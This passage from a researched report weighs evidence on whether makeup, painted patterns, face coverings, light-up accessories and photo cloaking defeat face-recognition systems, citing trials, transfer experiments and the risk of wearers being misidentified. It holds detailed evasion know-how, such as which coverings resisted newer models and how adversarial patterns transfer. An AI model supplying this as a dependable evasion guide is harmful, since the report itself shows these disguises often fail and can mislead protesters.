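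## The case that disguises fail in practice, and the view in between

Most sceptics accept that researchers can fool a network with a pattern computed for that particular network. They doubt that the paint and clothing people actually wear will fool police software, or keep fooling it after an update. Some add that a disguise that defeats the software may still draw the attention of the people using it.

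### Untested products and new versions

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the American security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about clothes with printed patterns that companies sell as protection from face recognition. He liked the idea but worried that it was "mostly security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. He argued that nobody should trust such a product without serious testing, and that one that passes may still fail against the next version of the software.

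The second part of the objection is harder to answer, because nobody can test a garment against software that doesn't exist yet. The wearer also won't know when an update happens. Police can re-index a watchlist of 10,000 faces in seconds, so a design that worked one day could fail the next, even with the same cameras.

Some sellers and reviewers test these clothes, but rarely against face recognition. Fast Company Middle East reported that a new brand, noRecognition, promises patterns that can scramble 11 computer vision models. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter walked past a home security camera in clothes from several brands. Every garment from two of the brands prevented the camera's "human detected" alert, but a program that estimates body pose still detected the reporter. Neither test compared a face with a gallery, and a camera that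 sends no alert may still record a clear picture of the face.

Recognition companies also make untested claims. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that when the Italian brand Cap_able launched its patterned clothes, the vendor NtechLab said its software still worked.

### The rise and fall of CV Dazzle

CV Dazzle, the project behind Chadha's tutorial, has already gone through the kind of software change that Schneier describes. Adam Harvey started it in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. He designed it to defeat the Viola-Jones face detector, the best-known of the Haar cascades described in the first section.

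The Viola-Jones detector slides windows of many sizes across a greyscale image. Inside each window, it compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, because some parts of a face, such as the eyes, are usually darker than others, such as the cheeks. Suppose one comparison requires a difference of at least 20 brightness levels, and a bare face has a difference of 50. If makeup reduces that to 10, the detector is less likely to classify the window as a face.

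The detector groups these comparisons into 20 to 25 stages and discards a window as soon as it scores too low at any stage. The detector also typically needs two or three overlapping windows to pass before it reports a face, according to DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*. A disguise can therefore work while leaving most of the face visible, as long as it disrupts enough of the comparisons in one stage.

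Harvey reports in *CV Dazzle* that he tested five designs against four ready-made versions of the detector, and they prevented detection in 19 of the 20 combinations. The tests used still photographs with passport-style lighting, and he warns that other lighting would move the shadows and change the results. The designs worked against many systems because so many used the same detector files. Harvey writes in *HyperFace* that breaking one of these files meant breaking it everywhere, which is no longer true of neural detectors.

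A neural detector learns its own features from photographs of many kinds of faces, rather than relying only on contrasts between rectangles. It combines evidence from the whole face, so it may still detect one in which makeup has reversed some of the usual contrasts. Harvey also suspects that developers have since trained detectors on pictures of his designs.

*Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016) shows an example of Facebook's detector finding a face despite CV Dazzle. *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (2024) reports that CV Dazzle examples failed to hide faces from a modern commercial recogniser. Neither paper gives a failure rate for a large set of these designs.

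Harvey doesn't dispute any of this. He says security systems probably dropped the old detector between 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 he has advised against using the first five designs. But he regards CV Dazzle as a strategy that designers have to adapt to each algorithm. On his archived project site, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage*, he suggests people ask "does design X work against algorithm Y?" In 2020 he published two new designs meant to defeat neural networks, but he gives no test figures for them.

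This defence doesn't help a protester who doesn't know which algorithm the police use. Harvey himself says that nobody can properly design or test a look without knowing the algorithm, and that trying it on a phone doesn't show whether it works. One American makeup artist needed five attempts, the last with stick-on gems, to stop her iPhone from recognising her, and she still had no evidence that the look would work against police software.

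### How much of the face the paint covers

Some biometrics researchers think disguises fail because embedding models can identify a person from whatever remains visible. During the American protests of 2020, Christian Rathgeb of Hochschule Darmstadt told Digital Trends that deep face recognition was "highly robust to facial occlusion or masking". In the same article, *'Dazzle' makeup won't trick facial recognition. Here's what experts say will*, another biometrics researcher, Anil Jain of Michigan State University, said that a mask or bandana was enough to throw off most systems. Harvey also recommended a mask, as the easier option.

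Rathgeb's group soon published results that qualify his claim. In *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of photographs from the internet, each showing the same person with and without a tattooed or painted face. The decorations were ordinary, such as festival paint, and not designed to fool software. The researchers ran three face detectors on the photographs, then compared the pairs with ArcFace and a commercial recogniser, allowing one false match in a thousand.

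| Share of the face covered | Faces the detectors missed | Pairs ArcFace failed to match | Pairs the commercial system failed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a third | 0% to 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| One to two thirds | 2.5% to 6.6% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Over two thirds | 13.6% to 20.4% | 30.9% | 19.8% |

The failures include photographs from which the software produced no embedding. At the heaviest coverage, these account for about two thirds of ArcFace's failures, so heavy decoration caused more failures by hiding the face from the detector than by shifting the embedding.

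The results suggest that a few stripes of improvised paint would do very little to prevent a match, and that even a mostly covered face is usually matched. But a failure rate of 20% to 31% is too high to call these systems highly robust to heavy paint. A search of millions of faces would need a stricter threshold and would probably miss more matches. However, the figures combine paint with tattoos, which appear in half the photographs.

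### One good frame

If a disguise fails in one frame of a video, that frame may be enough for a match. Similarly, Wilber and colleagues pointed out that Facebook needed only a few good detections of a person in photographs to start building a recognition model, even if it missed the face in other pictures.

Suppose a disguise reduces the chance of recognition to 10% per frame, and a camera takes 30 frames in a second. If the frames are independent, the chance that at least one produces a match is

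1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

So a disguise that works 90% of the time would fail within a second in 96% of cases.

But neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. If all 30 frames succeeded or failed together, the chance of recognition would stay at 10%. If they were equivalent to five independent frames, it would be 41%. A second camera adds much more independent information than another frame from the first. Someone who walks past ten cameras, with an independent 10% chance of recognition at each, has a 65% chance of being recognised at least once.

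The operator can also require several matches before the system raises an alert. This table shows the chance of an alert from 30 independent frames:

| Matches required | Disguised face, 10% per frame | Plain face, 50% per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 59% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 18% | almost 100% |

Such a rule reduces false alerts and hardly affects the recognition of undisguised people, but it makes it much easier for people in disguise to avoid recognition. Guetta and colleagues seem to have had a similar rule in mind. Their system recognised people wearing the calculated makeup in 1.22% of frames, which they considered too few to matter in a realistic operational setting. At that rate, the chance of at least one match in 30 independent frames is 31%, but the chance of three or more is only 0.6%.

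With fewer false alerts, the operator could lower the threshold, which would raise the chance of recognising a disguised face in each frame. An investigator with recorded footage doesn't need an alert rule and can pick the clearest frame.

One match can also reveal where else the person has been. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* quotes The Guardian saying that modern systems can follow individuals across cameras. If the software has linked a person's appearances along a route, a match at one camera identifies them at all the others, including those where the disguise worked. The protester therefore has to keep the disguise on for the whole journey, not only at the protest.

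### Drawing attention

Bold paint may confuse software by making a face unusual, but it also draws people's attention. Erik Learned-Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Communications of the ACM that makeup won't help someone be inconspicuous if it makes them "look like a mime artist". L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?*, published during protests against immigration raids in 2025, warned that colourful designs could make wearers a target for police and that tear gas and pepper spray cling to oil-based makeup.

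Paint can also help investigators directly. An officer tracing a woman with silver triangles on her face can follow the triangles from camera to camera without an embedding, perhaps back to the place where she put them on. Other details also narrow the search. Learned-Miller gives the example of hair colour, which may distinguish someone from three other people but not from 50.

Face paint makes people easy to pick out when few others wear it. It stands out less when many do, but Learned-Miller expects that if everyone wore such makeup, developers would find a way around it, as they did with masks during the pandemic. If so, widespread use would give developers a reason to train their networks on painted faces.

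### Raising the cost, or making a point

Some people argue that a disguise can be worth wearing if it makes mass surveillance slower or more expensive, even though the police could still identify any particular person who wears one.

Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021) partly support this view in *SoK*, a survey of tools for avoiding facial recognition. They found no tool that gives strong, lasting protection as recognisers change, and only 12 of the 30 proposals they counted had been tested on a real-world system. But they point out that these tools were designed for use against large systems that aren't looking for anyone in particular. They expect the tools to fail if an operator targets someone, for example by hiring a private investigator.

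To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose police want to name all 20,000 people in footage of a march, and examiners spend ten minutes on each face the software can't match. If disguises raise the unmatched share from 10% to 40%, the examiners have 6,000 more faces to check, which takes 1,000 hours. If the police only want to name one speaker, the disguise adds ten minutes of work.

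Much of that cost disappears if a software update restores the old match rate. The operator pays for the update once, while protesters must buy and apply a disguise every time they go out. The argument is therefore strongest for cheap disguises that are expensive to counter, and weak for fashion such as Cap_able's, whose most expensive garment the Mozilla Foundation found on sale for $770.

Others value disguise mainly as visible protest. Between 2019 and 2021, the London collective The Dazzle Club wore anti-surveillance makeup to protest against the city's cameras. Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, says in Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026) that her clothes are meant "to make a problem visible and to provoke a reaction". She concedes in The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* that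 the clothes can't protect wearers forever. Some academics criticise such protests as too individualistic. Harvey replies that collective action can grow out of them, and he wants legal as well as technical measures against mass surveillance.

Protest makeup works as a protest if people see it, whether or not it fools a camera. It becomes dangerous when wearers also believe that it hides them. Schneier mainly worries that people will mistakenly rely on these products, and the same worry applies to Chadha's tutorial. A protester who believed the tutorial might go to a march they would otherwise have avoided, or go without a mask.

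### Where the sides part

The disagreement comes down to three points:

- How well do disguises perform on real faces in front of cameras? Supporters point to experiments with printed glasses and calculated makeup, and sceptics to the poor record of improvised paint.
- Does a disguise designed against one model survive a change to another? Protesters can't alter footage that police may later search again with a newer model.
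- How well can the operator respond, by detecting disguises, retraining the network or lowering the threshold, and how many extra false alerts would that cause?

Even if a disguise doesn't work every time, a modest effect across a large crowd would be enough to make surveillance harder, provided the operator can't easily undo it.

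## Do paint, makeup and face coverings work on real people in front of cameras?

Three teams have published tests of how often software recognises disguised people in front of cameras. In 2021, Guetta and colleagues tested calculated makeup on 20 people, and the most effective disguise cut recognition to about 1%. In 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Camouflage* on 20 people with painted faces, where the most effective disguise cut recognition to 80%. Petrelli and colleagues, also in 2026, tested fabric face coverings, goggles, light-up glasses and light-up hats on 39 people, and the most effective disguise cut recognition to 18%. These figures are hard to compare because the teams used different networks, counted different things and started from different recognition rates for bare faces.

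### Calculated makeup in a corridor

Guetta and colleagues wanted makeup that an airport guard would not notice. They assumed the wearer knew nothing about the target system, so they planned the makeup on a surrogate model, FaceNet, and tested it on ArcFace. For each participant, software identified the parts of the face that contributed most to recognition, and the team added makeup to those parts of a photograph. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the person's face in a natural style. Guetta said the copy was not perfect "but it still worked", according to Biometric Update's *Researchers use makeup to elude facial recognition via novel black-box attack*.

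The researchers put the participants on a watchlist and filmed them with two cameras as they walked along a corridor. ArcFace recognised them in 47.57% of frames without makeup, 33.73% with randomly chosen natural makeup and 1.22% with the calculated makeup. When the team added the calculated makeup to image files instead, ArcFace recognised nobody.

Biometric Update, citing Vice, reported a success rate of 98% for the calculated makeup. Ben-Gurion University's *Researchers Defeated Advanced Facial Recognition Tech Using Makeup* also gives a rate "as high as 98 percent". The figure probably comes from the 98.78% of frames in which ArcFace did not recognise the wearer. But ArcFace also failed to recognise bare faces in 52% of frames and faces with random makeup in 66%. A fairer measure is the share of recognitions that the makeup prevented, which was 97% for the calculated makeup and 29% for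 the random makeup.

The low starting point is a bigger problem. Even the bare face was recognised in only 47.57% of frames, and many of those matches may have been only just above the threshold. That rate is still enough to catch someone on a walk, because the cameras take many frames. If the scores follow a bell curve and makeup moves the whole curve down without changing its width, going from 47.57% to 1.22% takes a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations. After the same shift, a better recogniser that matched the bare face in 99% of frames would still match the wearer in about 55%. Random makeup, with a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, would leave it at 98%.

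The rates count only frames in which the software detected a face. They therefore measure the makeup's effect on the embedding and exclude any success it had in hiding the face from the detector.

The 1.22% is also an average over 20 people. If everyone appeared in the same number of frames, ArcFace could have recognised each person in about one frame in 82, or one person in 24% of their frames and the other 19 never. An operator who acts on a single match might catch many of the wearers in the first case, but only one in the second.

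Guetta told Communications of the ACM that normal makeup "did not succeed in fooling the facial recognition models". The makeup reduced the number of matching frames, but a system that recognises someone in a third of frames will almost certainly find them during a walk.

### One painted pattern for everyone

Guetta's method needs a separate design for each face and a skilled person to apply it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues, whose work the Luxembourg Army funded, looked for a single pattern that would work on any face and that people could paint on quickly. They suggest it for protests and parades.

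They began with photographs, using software to lay a semi-transparent pattern of stripes or chevrons over each face and adjust it to lower the similarity score. They did this with four networks and tested each resulting pattern on all four. This table gives the results for chevrons of any colour. Accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which a network correctly recognised the person.

| Pattern calculated on | Tested on IResNet50, synthetic training faces | Tested on FaceNet | Tested on IResNet50, real training faces | Tested on TransFace, a transformer |
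|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 97.2 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| IResNet50, synthetic training faces | 50.7 | 9.0 | 82.8 | 85.3 |
| FaceNet | 55.5 | 0.6 | 57.9 | 36.4 |
| IResNet50, real training faces | 68.3 | 15.2 | 64.4 | 78.5 |
| TransFace | 42.3 | 2.3 | 53.0 | 46.6 |

Of the four networks, only FaceNet did worst against the pattern calculated for it. A pattern should work best on its own network, so the search evidently failed to find the most damaging pattern for the other three. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that such a search can get stuck at a pattern that no small change would improve, even though a very different pattern would work better.

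Restricting the colours generally weakened the patterns. With a restricted palette, TransFace still had an accuracy of 95.7% against the chevrons calculated on it.

The team also tried 100 random patterns. The three transformers and the three IResNets trained on real faces averaged at least 99% accuracy. The FaceNet in the table averaged 84%, and the most effective random pattern cut its accuracy to 27%.

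A flat overlay ignores the shape of the face, so the team had ChatGPT's image generator redraw 92 photographs of 32 people as though their faces had been painted. On these images, the best pattern cut the average accuracy of ten networks to 26.2%, while a random pattern left it at 88.0%.

Three painters then applied three patterns in turn to 20 volunteers, usually taking five to ten minutes for each. One pattern was random, one was the best from the earlier stages, and one was a calculated pattern with restricted colours. The team took 1,120 photographs of the volunteers, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. Average accuracy was 99.5% for bare faces, 94.9% with the random pattern, 82.8% with the restricted colours and 80.2% with the best pattern.

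| Network | Best pattern, generated images | Best pattern, painted faces | Random pattern, painted faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 16.2 | 48.7 | 90.8 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.5 | 55.3 | 90.0 |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic SFace | 4.1 | 68.0 | 90.2 |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic IDiff-Face | 36.5 | 78.7 | 90.7 |
| IResNet50, trained on real faces | 31.0 | 80.1 | 95.7 |
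| TransFace (transformer) | 49.7 | 90.7 | 97.1 |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 48.7 | 94.1 | 98.5 |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 44.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| IResNet100, trained on real faces | 11.7 | 95.0 | 98.4 |
| IResNet18, trained on real faces | 16.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 26.2 | 80.2 | 94.9 |

The best pattern was calculated on TransFace, so the TransFace row shows the result when the disguiser had access to the network itself. TransFace's accuracy on the painted faces was still 90.7%.

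Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers are significantly more robust than convolutional networks. That was true of the generated images, but on painted faces two convolutional networks, IResNet18 and IResNet100, did better than all three transformers. The IResNet50 in the fifth row has the same training set as these two and is between them in size, but it did much worse. None of network type, training set or size fully explains the ranking. The FaceNets and the networks trained on synthetic faces were clearly the weakest.

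### Why the paint did less than the pictures predicted

The team presents its simulation as a way to rank patterns and networks without painting anybody. The simulation ranked the three patterns correctly on average, but it greatly exaggerated the difference between the two calculated ones. The best pattern beat the restricted-colour one by 43 percentage points on generated images and by less than three on painted faces. The simulation ranked networks poorly. IResNet18 was among the five easiest to fool on generated images but the hardest to fool on painted faces.

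Small painting errors explain little of the lost effect. The team had tested ten versions of each calculated pattern, with slight changes in colour, width and angle. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for most networks, and by 4.3 points at most. The painters may have made larger errors, which could explain some of the loss.

The photographs probably matter more. The generated images started from Labeled Faces in the Wild, where two pictures of a person can differ in age, place and lighting. In the painting trial, the team took all of a volunteer's pictures on one day, in good and consistent light, and set each network's threshold using the bare-face photographs from those sessions. The paint moved the scores well towards the threshold, but often not below it. The same paint might prevent more matches against an old custody photograph.

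The image generator may also have exaggerated the effect by changing the faces as it added the paint. As a check, the team asked it to redraw photographs without adding a pattern, and the networks recognised between 98.3% and 100% of the redrawn faces. But the generator could still have changed the faces more when it added paint.

The volunteers' own glasses gave them no extra protection. Average accuracy was about two percentage points higher when people wore them, and the FaceNets were the only exception.

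Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a very strict threshold because letting a stranger in is a serious error. They also conjecture that the paint would work better in searches of very large galleries, such as India's Aadhaar identity database, which also need strict thresholds.

The phone reports are weak evidence. The paper doesn't give the number of people who tried or how often the phones failed. Face ID also uses an infrared depth sensor, so it may respond to paint differently from a street camera. Rejecting an owner's painted face also causes little trouble on a phone, since the owner can type a passcode.

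The conjecture about galleries is plausible for automatic alerts but less so for ranked lists, which don't depend on a threshold. The team did not test it, but Petrelli and colleagues compared a small gallery with a larger one.

### Coverings, goggles and light

Petrelli and colleagues first asked six product designers how they would avoid recognition, without discussing how the software works. The designers produced 120 ideas. In spring 2021 the researchers made rough versions of all or part of 50 of these ideas and tried them on their own faces. Nineteen defeated every combination of camera and software they used.

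Most of the makeup failed, as did masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible. Every successful disguise hid these areas, so the researchers inferred that they mattered most. One geometric makeup design worked, which they offer as evidence that people don't need computing knowledge to disguise themselves. However, one of the two networks in these early tests was a FaceNet, the type that did worst against random patterns in the Luxembourg trial.

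The team developed seven disguises for volunteers to wear. Three were snoods, tubes of thin patterned fabric pulled up over the face. The other four were safety goggles, glasses that shone light at the camera, a "halo hat" that lit the face with white light, and a "rainbow hat" that cast moving coloured light on it. The team dropped some stronger versions of the light-based disguises for comfort and safety, and later called this a mistake.

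In the first trial, 14 white volunteers walked through a hall, a corridor and a gate with a camera at face height. At the gate, both networks recognised every bare face. In the hall and the corridor, one network scored below 70% even for bare faces. The other scored above 70% only for bare faces, the switched-off halo hat and, in the corridor, one of the snoods.

The hall camera pointed down from a high corner, and a row of spotlights made the light in the corridor change sharply. The poor camera placement evidently hindered recognition as much as some of the disguises did, so a failed match there is weak evidence that a disguise worked. The researchers used the gate for their main trial because it was the hardest test for the disguises.

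### Results by disguise and skin tone

The main trial, in July 2023, had 39 volunteers. The team describes 22 as white, nine as brown (all from India) and eight as black (all from Nigeria). Each walked up to the camera bare-faced and then in each disguise, with the glasses and the two hats tested both on and off. That made 11 conditions and 429 clips. The gallery held one portrait of each volunteer, taken at the start of the session. The software examined two frames per second and gave each clip the name that came up most often.

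The researchers ran every clip through 54 set-ups, which combined three face detectors, six embedding models and three ways of measuring distance. In January 2024 they ran the same clips through three newer embedding models. The table shows the percentage of people correctly recognised in 2023 and 2024, using the best set-up for each disguise.

| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
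| None | 100 → 100 | 89 → 100 | 88 → 100 |
| Halo hat, off | 82 → 91 | 89 → 100 | 88 → 100 |
| Halo hat, on | 55 → 45 | 78 → 100 | 75 → 88 |
| Rainbow hat, off | 64 → 100 | 78 → 100 | 62 → 88 |
| Rainbow hat, on | 68 → 76 | 89 → 100 | 75 → 88 |
| Light-up glasses, off | 73 → 86 | 89 → 100 | 62 → 100 |
| Light-up glasses, on | 59 → 73 | 89 → 100 | 62 → 88 |
| Goggles | 40 → 68 | 44 → 89 | 43 → 38 |
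| Snood with crosses | 48 → 95 | 56 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 → 90 | 33 → 89 | 25 → 50 |
| Snood with lines | 18 → 76 | 33 → 100 | 25 → 62 |

Choosing the best set-up separately for each disguise makes the disguises look weaker than they were. Petrelli and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator has one set-up, and several of those they tested recognised nobody in the snoods. But many set-ups also did badly on bare faces. The best two recognised 100% and 95% of white volunteers with bare faces, and the third recognised only 77%.

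The team takes the closeness of its bare-face results to the 89% that Mansfield found on British streets as a sign that its test was realistic. That comparison is generous, because the team's software processed one person at a time and searched a gallery of only 39 people, while Mansfield's had to pick people out of crowds and search a far larger gallery.

The differences between skin tones are also uncertain because the groups were small and differed in age. One person changes the rate by about 11 percentage points among brown volunteers and 12.5 among black volunteers. The white volunteers were mostly university colleagues aged up to 76, while the others were students in their twenties and thirties.

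Petrelli and colleagues write that the lit halo hat made black volunteers easier to recognise, because the light brought out their features, while it washed out the features of white volunteers. But in their own 2023 results, recognition of black volunteers fell from 88% bare-faced to 75% with the hat lit, or from seven people to six. The light seems to have hidden white faces much more than black or brown ones, but the figures don't show that it helped the software recognise black faces. The rainbow hat fits their claim a little better, since the software recognised one more black volunteer with the lights on than off, but differences of one person can easily mislead.

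The switched-off versions also show how much of the effect came from the object itself. For white volunteers, recognition in 2023 was 64% with the rainbow hat switched off and 68% with it switched on, so the coloured light added nothing. The glasses lowered recognition to 73% when switched off and 59% when switched on, so about two thirds of their effect came from wearing the frames.

### Newer software and a larger gallery

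By 2024, software recognised most people in the snoods, but the goggles had lost little of their effect. The best of the newer models, QMagFace, was designed for difficult images, such as those taken at awkward angles. Petrelli and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of one leading set-up from each year to estimate how much each disguise lowered the odds of recognition. In 2023, the snood with lines multiplied the odds by 0.05 and the snood with crosses by 0.22. With the newer software, these factors rose to 0.24 and 0.64. For the goggles, the factor was 0.24 in 2023 and 0.25 in 2024. A factor of 0.25 would reduce a 50% chance of recognition to 20%.

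The goggles may have kept working because they hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and software can't recover features the camera didn't record. The thin snoods let some of the face's shape show through, and better software can make more use of such faintly visible features.

The team then added 3,000 strangers from Labeled Faces in the Wild to the gallery and tested a single QMagFace set-up. The next table gives recognition rates with 39 people in the gallery and with the strangers added. The figures for 39 people differ from those above because this test used one set-up throughout.

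| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 → 95 | 100 → 100 | 88 → 88 |
| Snood with crosses | 95 → 68 | 100 → 75 | 88 → 75 |
| Snood with blobs | 71 → 30 | 78 → 75 | 38 → 38 |
| Snood with lines | 62 → 20 | 78 → 75 | 0 → 12 |
| Goggles | 50 → 24 | 67 → 11 | 38 → 12 |

The larger gallery hardly affected bare faces, but it made the goggles and some of the snoods much more effective. This partly supports the conjecture of Borsukiewicz and colleagues. When a covering removes much of the evidence, more strangers resemble what remains, and one of them can get the most votes in a clip. But the results for galleries of 1,000 and 3,000 didn't differ significantly, so the test can't be used to predict what would happen with a gallery of a billion. The test also didn't include painted faces.

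Adding strangers to the gallery sometimes helped the software. Petrelli and colleagues give the example of a clip in which the right person gets four votes and a rival gets five. If two of the rival's votes go to a stranger in the larger gallery instead, the right person wins. This could explain small increases such as the one from 0% to 12%, which reflects a single person.

The team also tried giving the software five photographs of each person instead of one, taking the extra four from the bare-faced video. Recognition fell by about 20% for bare faces and changed little for disguised ones. This goes against the guidance that police should consider putting several images of a person on a watchlist, and against the idea that extra photographs help defeat disguises. The researchers suspect that the additional poses brought different people's embeddings closer together. The result comes from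 only two FaceNet set-ups, so it may not apply to better networks.

Examining five or ten frames per second instead of two made no significant difference. The software identified the person in each clip by a majority vote across frames, so a few good frames could not outweigh many bad ones. Extra frames would help more in a live watchlist system that raises an alert on a single match, and the snoods and goggles might hide people less well from such a system.

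### Disguises that point to someone else

A disguise can also cause the software to identify the wearer as someone else. When the person in the video was white and bare-faced, the software's most frequent wrong answer was a bearded man from India, whom it named 55 times. The next most frequent wrong answer came up 20 times. When the white volunteers wore disguises, the software named the bearded man about 950 times.

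The disguises raised the rate of mistakes by roughly 70%. Most of that 17-fold increase in the count came from having ten disguised conditions and only one bare-faced one. Ten conditions would have produced about 550 mistakes even if the disguises had no effect.

Petrelli and colleagues suggest that the man has a "common face", but in the 2024 retest the person most often named by mistake was a woman from India. Which faces are common seems to depend on the embedding model as well as the face, so nobody could predict who would be named by mistake when a stranger wore a disguise. The mistakes also often matched people with different skin tones, so an examiner would notice some of them at a glance.

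A gallery of 39 people exaggerates any one person's risk of being wrongly matched, because the errors are spread across so few people. A strict threshold should also prevent many wrong matches, since a partly covered face will rarely score very high against anyone. The risk is greater in searches of recorded footage, because if a protester's disguise pushes the right name off the list of candidates, the examiner sees only other people.

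### Commercial and police systems

None of the three trials measured recognition by a commercial or police system. Petrelli and colleagues avoided commercial software so that the volunteers' faces would stay on the team's own computers. No one seems to have published a test of a police system on people wearing makeup, paint or snoods, though police forces and vendors may have run their own.

The closest evidence comes from tests of other objects or other kinds of image. Wei and colleagues describe tests of 3D-printed pieces worn on the face, whose shape and surface were calculated to mislead recognisers. The pieces got past four commercial services that check for fake faces, two mobile systems and two access control systems. They need specialised printing and must fit the face precisely, so their success is weak evidence about paint. Ibsen and colleagues tested a commercial recogniser on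 painted and tattooed faces, but only in photographs from the internet.

In July 2021, however, the vendor Corsight announced that its Fortify product could identify people wearing both a motorcycle helmet and a face covering. Biometric Update repeated the claim without giving error rates. The National Physical Laboratory later tested Corsight's software on undisguised volunteers.

### Makeup, paint and coverings compared

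The bell-curve calculation used for the corridor trial allows a rough comparison of makeup and paint. The last column gives an estimate of how often a recogniser would match the disguised person if it matched their bare face 99% of the time.

| Disguise | Bare face recognised | Disguised face recognised | Estimate from a 99% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random natural makeup (Guetta and colleagues) | 47.6% | 33.7% | 98% |
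| Calculated natural makeup (Guetta and colleagues) | 47.6% | 1.2% | 55% |
| Random bold pattern (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | 99.5% | 94.9% | 92% |
| Best calculated bold pattern (Borsukiewicz and colleagues) | 99.5% | 80.2% | 73% |

These estimates are rough, especially for the painted patterns, whose figures average ten very different networks. But they suggest that much of the apparent conflict between 1.2% and 80.2% comes from differences in the baselines. In both trials the calculated design did far better than the random one, which supports the researchers who say that calculation matters. For both trials, the estimates also suggest that a good system with good photographs would recognise the wearer more than half the time.

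Calculated makeup had a larger effect than the painted pattern, perhaps because Guetta's team designed the makeup for each face, while the pattern was the same for everyone. The makeup is also the disguise least conspicuous to bystanders, but a crowd could not easily copy it. Bold paint is easier to share and apply.

Coverings hide part of the face from the camera, so the wearer doesn't have to calculate anything. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity than their paint, which they intend as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. How well a covering works depends on which part of the face it hides. Goggles cover a small area but remained effective against newer software, while the masks that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible failed to prevent recognition even in 2021.

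Chadha's tutorial told protesters to improvise, so the random painted pattern is the test closest to that advice. When the pattern was painted on real faces, the three transformers and two of the IResNets were still between 97% and 99% accurate.

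## Does a disguise survive an unknown or newer model?

A protester in Delhi doesn't know which embedding model the police run, and the police can replace it after the march. A calculated disguise therefore has to transfer, meaning it must work on a network the disguiser has never seen and, if the police keep their footage, on networks that don't exist yet. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from cloaking, a related technique in which people alter their photographs before publishing them.

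### Why a pattern carries over to another network

Separately trained face networks learn similar features. Many train on the same collections of celebrity photographs, and all of them have to tell people apart by their eyes, noses and mouths. McNeely-White and colleagues converted one network's embeddings into another's with a linear map, which suggests that the networks arrange faces in much the same way. A change that makes a nose look like someone else's to one network will probably have some of the same effect on another.

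But the software that calculates a pattern uses whatever lowers the surrogate model's score, including quirks that come from the surrogate's design, training photographs or random starting weights. Another network may not have these quirks.

In the earlier example, small changes to 10,000 pixels lowered a score from 0.70 to 0.20. If a second network is as sensitive to each pixel as the first, but some of those changes raise its score instead of lowering it, the pattern works less well against it.

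| Pixels on which the two networks agree | Fall in the second network's score | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 50% | about 0 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.42, the pattern still prevents a match if the networks agree on 90% of the pixels, but not if they agree on 75%. Two unrelated networks would agree on about half the pixels by chance, which would make the pattern no better than random noise.

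In *LowKey* (2021), Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues measured transfer between real networks. They trained eight networks on the same five million photographs, using two designs (IR and ResNet), two depths (50 and 152 layers) and two margin losses (ArcFace and the similar CosFace). They altered people's gallery photographs to defeat one network and searched the gallery with the others. This table gives, for the four deeper networks, the percentage of searches in which the right person still appeared among the top 50 candidates.

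| Photographs altered to defeat | IR, ArcFace | IR, CosFace | ResNet, ArcFace | ResNet, CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 96.7 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| IR, ArcFace | 0.1 | 26.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| IR, CosFace | 1.5 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| ResNet, ArcFace | 21.1 | 28.2 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| ResNet, CosFace | 19.9 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| All four at once | 2.1 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

The alterations worked best on the network they were made for, fairly well on one of the same design, and less well on the other design. The software can target all four networks at once, and changes that affect all four are more likely to affect a fifth. On the four shallower networks, which the software had not used, the right person appeared in only 2.4% to 4.2% of searches. But those networks were similar to the four it had used and were trained on the same photographs. A police supplier's network, trained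 on private photographs, could differ much more.

*AuraMask* reports a similar result for its photo filters. Filters trained against ArcFace alone transferred poorly to other networks, but adding a second network to the training produced filters that also worked on a third, FaceNet. Wei and colleagues call transfer to unknown commercial systems a central challenge for worn patterns. They describe GenAP, which restricts the pattern to images a pre-trained image generator can produce. This probably helps because it excludes many of the noise-like patterns that exploit a single network's quirks.

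### How cloaking changes the gallery

Unlike a disguise, which changes the probe, cloaking changes the gallery entry. A woman who cloaks her photographs hopes that any company that collects them will store a misleading embedding under her name, so that a later street-camera image of her bare face will not match it.

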